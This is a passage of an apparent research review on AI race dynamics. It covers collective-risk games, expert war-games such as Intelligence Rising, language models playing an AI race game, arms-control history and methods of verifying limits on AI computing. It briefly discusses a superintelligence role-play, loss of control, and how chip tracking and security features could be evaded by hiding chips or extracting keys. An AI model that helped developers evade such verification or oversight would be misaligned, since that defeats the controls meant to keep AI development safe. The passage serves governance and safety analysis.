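If the line could be anywhere in a range of w chips, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by 1/w. That reduction is worth €15/w to the buyer, on top of the usual €0.05. The total exceeds the €1 price only if w is below about 16.

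Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided disaster when the range was 20, 30 or 100 chips wide, but four out of ten did when it was 10 chips wide. The change came where it should have, as calculated, although the other six groups failed in a game that rewarded cooperation.

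In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the test with 240 people over ten rounds, which let players respond to each other. Their game resembles Milinski's, but players could exchange proposals and pledges, and missing the target cost them 90% of their remaining money. With a known target of $120, nine out of ten groups succeeded. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, groups had an average 42% chance of avoiding disaster.

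Despite that result, the groups mostly cooperated. Players could have removed the danger completely only by giving up all their money. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total contribution for the group was $107. The groups contributed $101, whereas selfish players would have contributed about $11.

Other groups faced the same uncertainty for five rounds and then received a warning that narrowed it. When the new range was $84 to $156, the best total rose to $156, but groups contributed only $109, so cooperation did fall short here. When the new range was $108 to $132, they contributed $124 and had a 61% chance of avoiding disaster, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 42%. Only two of these ten groups reached the $132 that guaranteed safety, which required $22 per player.

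In all these games, players knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, an early version of Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' 2015 paper *On the Provision of Public Goods*, also tested groups that didn't know them, and these groups did particularly badly. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the cost fairly. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports that communication helped groups, but it had no effect on genuine free riders.

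### What this could mean for an AI agreement

Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, or even the odds for each level. If the experiments are a guide, governments could sincerely agree that there is a dangerous level, announce an ambitious limit and then do much less than they promised. Better measurements of dangerous capabilities would help, but perhaps only if they were very precise.

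An AI race is also harder than these games, because a player who contributes too little only saves money, whereas a developer that skips safety work may also win the race. In the games, the players' contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one, but a careful AI company can't do much to make a careless rival's system safe. The game with numbers from 1 to 7 is a better comparison in that respect.

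In Barrett's theory of climate treaties, the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement if countries know where the threshold is, but otherwise they have to enforce it themselves. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an uncertain threshold, a fine of more than €8 for buying fewer than 20 chips would make it worthwhile to buy all 20 if everyone else did. A fine of more than €10 would make it worthwhile whatever the others did. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol as an example of such enforcement, because it restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

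For AI, this suggests choosing a limit that inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, and attaching a penalty to exceeding it. The limit wouldn't have to match the true danger threshold, because developers would want to avoid the penalty as well as the catastrophe. Rival states would still have to impose the penalty on each other.

Interim targets could also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which a target halfway through the game modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final one. An AI agreement could set early deadlines, such as one for admitting inspectors, so that each side can see whether the other is cooperating before either has given up much.

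### From students to companies and states

AI researchers have started using collective-risk games, but not necessarily to study AI developers. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) examines how AI persuasion affects groups of people trying to prevent an imaginary flood, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* replaces the people with language models. Neither shows how the leaders of an AI company would behave if their own project might cause the disaster.

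Companies and governments are groups, and groups tend to be less cooperative than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of play between groups with play between individuals, in games that mix cooperation with conflict. Groups were generally more competitive, which the paper attributes to greater fear of the other side and greater greed. The difference was larger when members had to decide jointly and when the conflict of interest was severe, and smaller when the opponent consistently reciprocated. Rival AI companies would therefore probably cooperate less than individual students do in experiments, but visibly matching a rival's restraint may help more between groups than between individuals.

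In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) tested whether experienced leaders care less about fairness than students do and accept any deal that leaves them better off. They recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and the more experienced leaders demanded more. If leaders bargain over AI in the same way, Chinese officials might reject a pause that preserved an American lead, even if they thought it would make China safer.

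## Simulated races with human experts and language models

The students in the experiments above could trust or betray each other, but they couldn't steal a rival's research, blockade an island or nationalise a company, as leaders in a real race could. Nobody can rerun a real race to see what difference such actions would make, so researchers have staged races in which experts play the leaders and can try almost anything. More recently, they have had language models play the developers in a much simpler game.

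### How Intelligence Rising works

The role-play game Intelligence Rising grew out of an exercise that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The players form four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn represents two years:

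1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and divides its research effort among the projects on a "technology tree". It can keep either choice secret.
3. A facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength, and often rolling dice.

"Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. When a team deploys it, whether it is safe usually depends partly on another dice roll. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all the teams can lose together.

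Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. AI companies arranged four of the games, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk.

### What the facilitators saw

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced, and those close to the top of the technology tree tended to leave safety until the last moment. In almost all games, the facilitator offered a chance to wait to the team about to deploy the most advanced AI. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players knew the risks well. Pauses often improved the outcome, but they came earlier, before anyone had reached AGI. This fits Abraham and colleagues' finding that restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

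In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it finishing. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common moves, and it could wipe out a lead in the final turn. Contest models usually leave this out. Facilitators also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would predict these attacks, but in the games, the threat of attack often failed to deter teams from going ahead.

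Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke those agreements in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often required a promise that whoever finished first would leave other states their autonomy. In the earlier two-player games, such a promise would make losing less terrible, so a country would need less trust in its rival before holding back. It would also give countries less reason to attack at the last minute. But the winner could break the promise once nobody could stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that states would have to build the guarantee into the AI systems themselves and let others check this, which would mean opening their most secret projects to a rival.

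### How far to trust these patterns

The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, but otherwise relied on memory. Each facilitator listed their observations, and a fourth author then led a session to group them. The paper therefore describes most patterns with phrases such as "in most games" and gives few counts. The three facilitators had also designed the game and had been comparing notes for years, so, as they acknowledge, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

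Some of the patterns come at least partly from the rules. Governments in the games usually reacted too late, but the designers had arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early. American governments found it harder than Chinese ones to nationalise companies, but the facilitators made them pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to defect, which may have given some of them the idea of defecting. These rules may be realistic, but the results aren't evidence that they are.

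The moderator's judgement matters in the same way. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another moderator might have decided that the ban made an invasion less likely.

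Players may also have been reckless at the end partly because they expected the game to finish soon. The games lasted between four and five hours on average, so players could probably guess when the last turn was coming and retaliation would no longer be possible. A failed gamble also harmed nobody in real life.

The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. They tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. But many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that even the confident portrayals were accurate. The finding therefore reflects how Western players imagine Chinese leaders would act, and a game with Chinese officials would be much more informative.

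Playing a superintelligence is even harder. The team behind the *AI 2027* forecast runs an exercise in which one player is the AI system and each 30-minute round represents a few months. Steven Adler, who played this role, admits in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. So it is not very reassuring if the human teams in such a game keep control of the AI.

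### Advising the president

RAND's exercises are shorter and put all the players on the same side. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios and says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which the players advise the American president. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

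The players' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

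This pattern agrees with the two-player models and suggests that the exercise could be used before a crisis to find out what officials disagree about. The players wanted the government to be able to check claims about AGI quickly and to judge whether a lead would last. But six runs with a scripted China can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to the advice.

### Language models in the AI race game

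Researchers can have a language model play the same race repeatedly, changing one rule or word at a time. For *Humans Are More Diverse*, a team including Fernández Domingos and Han had seven models play the two-company race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the players chose unsafe development under each cap on the risk of a setback.

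| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | First five rounds, all caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | – | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | almost 100% | – | almost 0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% | 54% |
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% | 73–83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% | 83% |

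The paper doesn't give exact rates at each cap for the two Claude models. For the other models, the rate at each cap comes from only ten races.

People behaved much the same under the 60% and 90% caps, but all three Gemini models were safer under the 90% cap. The cap made little difference to GPT-5-nano, mainly because it seldom chose unsafe development. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the state of the race hardly predicted its moves.

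Claude Opus 5's overall rate of 33% is consistent with being unsafe only under the 10% cap. That policy would be close to the best for two identical players, because the 10% cap is the only one under which they gain from both being unsafe. The model may have worked this out, or it may just have treated 10% as small. It might also behave quite differently against a rival that was not a copy of itself.

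Only the two OpenAI models played in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so it is unclear from these figures whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

### Knowing the rules and following the race

A model can make a valid move without understanding the game. To test for understanding, the researchers wrote 41 short questions and asked them in different wordings and formats, which produced 685 answers.

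| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

So the model that took this test could state that an unsafe move is worth 1.5 steps, but usually couldn't work out where the move would leave the players. In the race, the instructions give the current position and separate software keeps the score, so the model's arithmetic errors don't make the recorded score wrong. But a model that can't calculate an expected payoff is probably not choosing its moves by comparing expected payoffs.

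The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that is not one of the seven in the table. It shows that a model can recite the rules without being able to follow the race, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 or the Gemini models have the same problem. Newer models would probably do better at such simple arithmetic. Still, *Humans Are More Diverse* argues that researchers should check comprehension before they interpret behaviour, and its comparison of the seven models doesn't meet that standard.

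### The same game in different words

In another test, the researchers told Qwen eight stories about the same game and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, six of the stories changed Qwen's behaviour compared with a plain description of the game, by as much as 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant safe. A player who understood the game would not care which letter stood for which move. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time, so its moves are little evidence of strategy. The researchers add that they did not completely separate the effect of the letters from other differences between the races.

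Players made unsafe choices 61% of the time when the instructions included a card showing the immediate consequences of each move, and 52% of the time without it, although the confidence intervals overlap. The average payoff was nearly the same in both cases.

The largest effects came from telling models what kind of executive they were playing, using six descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. Among people, willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe choices. A researcher who told a model to play a reckless chief executive would therefore mostly be measuring how well the model follows instructions.

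### Comparing sequences of play

Behaviour can differ greatly even when averages are similar, so the researchers also compared the order of moves in the first five rounds. A clustering program, which groups similar sequences without predefined categories, found eleven patterns in 760 human and model sequences and left 13% ungrouped. Human players appeared in all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three, each made up mostly of safe moves.

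The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the source of each sequence. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It recognised 97% of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's sequences but only 33% of the human ones, because people played in many different ways.

Because of this lack of variety, thirty races between copies of one model are more like one person playing thirty times than like sixty people playing once. Running another thousand races would give a more precise estimate of what that model does with those instructions, but not of what people do.

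The models also reacted to different facts about the race. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next move and measured how much it relied on each of five such facts. For humans, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of this reliance, but the program predicted human moves barely better than chance. For GPT-5-nano, the rival's last move accounted for only 4% and the gap between the players for 44%. Claude Sonnet 5 looked most like the humans, at 51% for the rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 seemed similar at 43%, but the researchers think this figure is misleading because both copies of the model made the same choices under a given cap, so the rival's last move revealed which cap was in force.

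Earlier attempts to use language models in place of people have had mixed results. *Humans Are More Diverse* cites work by Aher and colleagues, whose models roughly reproduced the results of three of four human experiments but were unrealistically accurate in the fourth. It also cites market simulations by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which reproduced the broad differences between conditions but showed less variety than people do.

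### Finding moves and piloting designs

Expert games are probably most useful for finding moves that a mathematical model leaves out. For example, a treaty negotiator could ask one team to cheat on a draft agreement. If the team hides its research in a company that the treaty doesn't cover, the negotiator has found a loophole, even if the rest of the game is unrealistic.

These games are much less practical for measuring how well a policy works. Suppose inspections would reduce the share of treaties that players break from 50% to 25%. Researchers would need about 58 games with inspections and 58 without, all with a signed treaty, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games in four years, and few of them produced a treaty.

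Language models could easily play that many games, but the results would only show how language models behave. The models are better suited to testing the software and instructions before researchers pay human participants. Even in a pilot, their choices can mislead researchers about how people will behave. Fernández Domingos and Han mistakenly predicted that people would be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. A pilot with any of the Gemini models would have made them more confident in that prediction, while one with GPT-5.4-nano would have suggested the opposite.

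Neither method can estimate how likely a real AI race is to end in catastrophe, because each game's danger comes from its design. In Intelligence Rising, the danger depends on the designers' rules and on dice rolls, and in the AI race game, the researchers capped it. The games can still show how players respond to a given risk.

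## The historical record of arms races and arms control

The governments that built battleships, bombers and missiles against each other had real countries at stake, unlike the players in simulated races. Their budgets, intelligence estimates and treaties show what they feared, how they responded and when they managed to stop.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, devised the best-known model of an arms race between the world wars. Let x be one country's military spending and y its rival's. In a simple yearly version, x changes each year by

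ky − ax + g

Here k is how strongly the country responds to its rival's spending, a is how much the burden of its own spending holds it back, and g is its grievance against the rival, which is negative if there is goodwill. The rival's corresponding constants are l, b and h. Spending settles down if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the burden of spending restrains the two countries more than their responses to each other drive them on. Otherwise the race is unstable.

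The table shows each country's spending when the two countries are identical. In the stable race, k is 0.3 and a is 0.5. In the unstable races, k is 0.5 and a is 0.3. Grievance is 10 in the first two columns of figures and −10 in the last two.

| Year | Stable race | Unstable race | Unstable, with goodwill, starting at 45 | Unstable, with goodwill, starting at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
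| 1 | 26 | 34 | 44 | 56 |
| 5 | 40 | 124 | 38 | 62 |
| 10 | 47 | 383 | 19 | 81 |

In the stable race, spending levels off at 50 and would climb back to that level if both countries made a one-off cut. In the last two columns, 50 is a tipping point. The countries disarm if spending is below it and race if spending is above it, although their attitudes are the same in both cases. A modest joint cut from 55 to 45 would therefore turn the race into disarmament, much as a little more trust can lead both players to cooperate in a stag hunt.

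The expense of racing may restrain AI developers less than it restrained naval powers because, unlike battleships, AI products bring in money that companies can spend on more computing power.

Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations fitted the spending of the two European alliances before the First World War very well, but he had only four year-to-year changes to fit them to. Researchers who later studied the Cold War often found that each superpower's spending followed its own previous budget more closely than its rival's spending. It is similarly hard to tell how much of AI companies' spending is a response to rivals and how much is due to their expecting AI to be profitable.

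### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars. Only 3 of the other 71 disputes became wars.

Critics pointed out that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. In 1983, Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without one.

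Both studies also have a selection problem, because they include only countries that got into a serious dispute. If arms races frighten some countries into avoiding disputes, the data leave out those successes. As an invented example, suppose 100 pairs of rivals are in an arms race and 100 are not. Of the racing pairs, 20 have a dispute, and 10 of those go to war. Of the others, 60 have a dispute, and 12 of those go to war. Disputes between racing pairs are much more likely to become wars (50% compared with 20%), but racing pairs have slightly fewer wars overall.

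Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by identifying arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. However, countries also arm because they expect a war, which may explain part of the association. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that racing is sometimes a country's best option, for example when new technology makes the weapons it relies on obsolete.

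These studies give some reason to think that an AI race would make war more likely. But they count every race that ended without a war as harmless, and an AI race could end in a catastrophe without anyone fighting.

### Racing against a misjudged rival

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German army decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he learned that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

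The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger of falling behind. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States still deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

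Better information corrected both mistakes without ending either programme. By the time it arrived, the programmes had budgets, staff and new justifications. This suggests that the best time to find out whether a rival is racing is before committing heavily to a race.

Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States is making the same kind of mistake about China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier groups that had privileged information and something to gain from exaggerating foreign threats. The highest estimates of the missile gap came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington doesn't consistently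 act as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed exports of some powerful AI chips to China.

American intelligence has underestimated rivals' weapons programmes as well as exaggerated them. It expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. It also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, then wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq still had one. Together with the two cases of exaggerated fear, these errors are better evidence that governments judge secret programmes badly than that they err in any one direction.

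### Why arms control is rare

Inspections might help governments judge each other more accurately, but countries seldom agree to them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an agreement must let inspectors see enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they have learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

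Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspected country gains 60 if it cheats successfully and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 60%. Now suppose that the agreement is worth 35 to the inspecting country, whose inspectors also pick up military secrets. Those secrets would be worth 50 if the inspectors had enough access to detect all cheating, and proportionately less with less access. The inspecting country will keep its word as long as the chance of detection is below 70%. The two countries can therefore agree on inspections that catch between 60% and 70% of cheating.

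If the same inspections revealed twice as many secrets, the upper limit would fall to 35%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both countries. If they revealed half as many, even perfect detection would be safe.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, countries can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal only whether the other side is complying. This holds however tempting cheating is, because a country that is caught cheating at once is no better off than one that armed openly without an agreement. For AI, this means even a decisive prize would not rule out an agreement. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

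Two of the model's assumptions may not suit AI. In the model, inspectors can miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, whereas ordinary AI research could easily look like a forbidden project. The model also requires that the honest country be able to respond to cheating as quickly as it could have without the agreement, but a country that had disbanded its research teams during a pause would start further behind.

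Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different periods, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could check compliance using spies and newspaper reports. Limits on armies would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

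After 1991, American officials wanted inspectors to have access to every site where Iraq might hide weapons, including Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and even international inspections could serve that effort because the CIA had infiltrated the teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt.

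### A treaty that worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Both countries could move these missiles on vehicles and hide them from satellites, so verifying the ban required inspectors.

In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have learned too much about stealth technology and other secrets. Negotiators then designed narrower inspections. At a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, inspectors used a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. In the terms of the example above, inspectors learned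 fewer secrets for each unit of detection.

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991. The sensor was one reason for the agreement, and another was that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* puts more emphasis on such political change. According to New Books Network, it argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits both explanations, so it can't show how much a better sensor would have achieved under the previous Soviet leadership.

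In an article for War on the Rocks, Egel and Vaynman conclude from a range of historical cases that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones. This matters for the current American talks with China.

The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five-year delay partly supports this argument. But the treaty kept a class of missiles out of Europe for most of the time it was in force. A treaty on AI might likewise be worth having even if it lasted only long enough for safety research to catch up.

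### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had given up such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the programme ran through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

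The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention included no way to check compliance, and it reassured neither side. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too.

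Adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention later proved difficult because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating could also expose secrets. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors would need to see a great deal to tell which it was making. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence research without catching cheats.

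An AI treaty without inspectors would probably be at least as fragile as the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated. The two countries would have more to gain by cheating than the Soviet Union did, because AI might give one of them a lasting lead over every other country, which biological weapons were never likely to do.

### Two scales for a technology

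In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies countries can control by treaty. They rate 24 weapon technologies on two scales, some of them in more than one period, for 29 cases in total. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

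| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Intercontinental missiles since 1970 (best prospects, 2 cases) | Warships and aircraft (treaties with few or limited inspections, 16 cases) |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology (treaties with intrusive inspections, 6 cases) | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology and motor vehicles ("dead zone", 5 cases) |

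The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty in the "dead zone", where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is closely tied to a country's other military or industrial activities. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from most other activities, so an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's army or the rest of its industry. Countries could therefore accept the inspections that began after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

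In an essay in the RAND and Perry World House collection (Kreps and colleagues), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, because a program that coordinates delivery drones can also coordinate an attack. AI could also end up in almost every weapon and industry, so inspectors who examined its algorithms and training data might learn secrets about all of them. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

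This argument is strong for AI in weapons, but weaker for a race to superintelligence. The 2023 data set leaves out technologies that only improve weapons or form part of them. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as this kind of enabling technology, so it would not have qualified. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, but also that countries had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of treaties on microprocessors or electricity is therefore weak evidence about AI, which countries might gain a great deal from limiting.

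The distinction between military and civilian use also matters less if the danger is losing control of superintelligence, since a civilian system could be just as dangerous as a military one. Inspectors would instead need to distinguish large projects from small ones, or forbidden research from permitted research. Large data centres are quite easy to see, but the work inside them is not. A limit on the size of data centres would therefore be closer to the limits on warships than to the dead zone, while a limit on algorithms would be deep inside that zone.

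Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading countries and companies set standards that keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. The standards might require separate hardware, isolated networks or a technical mark in each military system. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. Vaynman and Volpe cite missiles as a precedent, because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets when the superpowers put them in underground silos, though the superpowers did this for other reasons. The cartel could help countries limit AI weapons later, but it would do little to slow a race between civilian laboratories.

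### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with chips, which are harder to hide than software. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, a large share of which come from Taiwan.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are | In use |
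| Sales and customs records | Who bought the chips | In use, with large gaps |
| Location software | Which country a chip is in | Exists, but voluntary |
| Security features in chips | Which software a chip is running | On sale, but vulnerable to a government that has the chip |
| Monitors attached to chips or networks | Whether a large training run is under way | Mostly designs and prototypes |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer described it truthfully | Research |
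| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Familiar from other fields, but no AI treaty uses them |

Chip tracking would have to be very accurate. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so 50,000 of them could complete a forbidden run in about 58 days. A country with 5 million such chips would need to hide only 1% of them to do this.

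Present methods are far less accurate than this. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The uncertainty in that estimate is larger than the hidden stock in the example. Inspectors might instead detect hidden chips by their electricity use, since 50,000 of them need roughly 70 megawatts, but a cheat could divide them between several sites.

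The problem also grows over time. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed for the forbidden system halved each year, then after three years a cheat could build it in the same 58 days with only 6,250 chips. These would use about 9 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre.

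Chips could help to monitor their own location and use. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that can show where its chips are, but customers choose whether to install it. Some chips also let a remote customer verify which software they are running, but their designers did not expect an attack by a government with unlimited access to the building. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected parts of Intel and AMD processors, which also undermined the protection of Nvidia chips connected to them.

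*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore recommends several methods that don't depend on each other. It describes six layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each layer had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. The combined chance would be lower if one trick, such as hiding a whole site, could defeat several layers at once.

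Baker and colleagues conclude that countries could eventually verify rules for large-scale AI development, but that nobody has built or thoroughly tested many of the necessary devices. They disagree with Vaynman and Volpe about whether inspectors would have to see a developer's secrets. The proposed devices would work like the sensor at the missile factory, showing whether a rule had been broken without revealing the model or its training data. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency spent several years from 1996 developing similar equipment for checking material from nuclear weapons, but never put it into use.

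Countries could therefore start verifying compliance with a limit on the construction of very large data centres almost immediately, but not with a limit on what developers do inside them. The naval treaties were also partial. They reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, while competition in other weapons continued. This suggests that if countries limited data centres, developers would probably put more effort into algorithms.

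### Two old dangers and one new one

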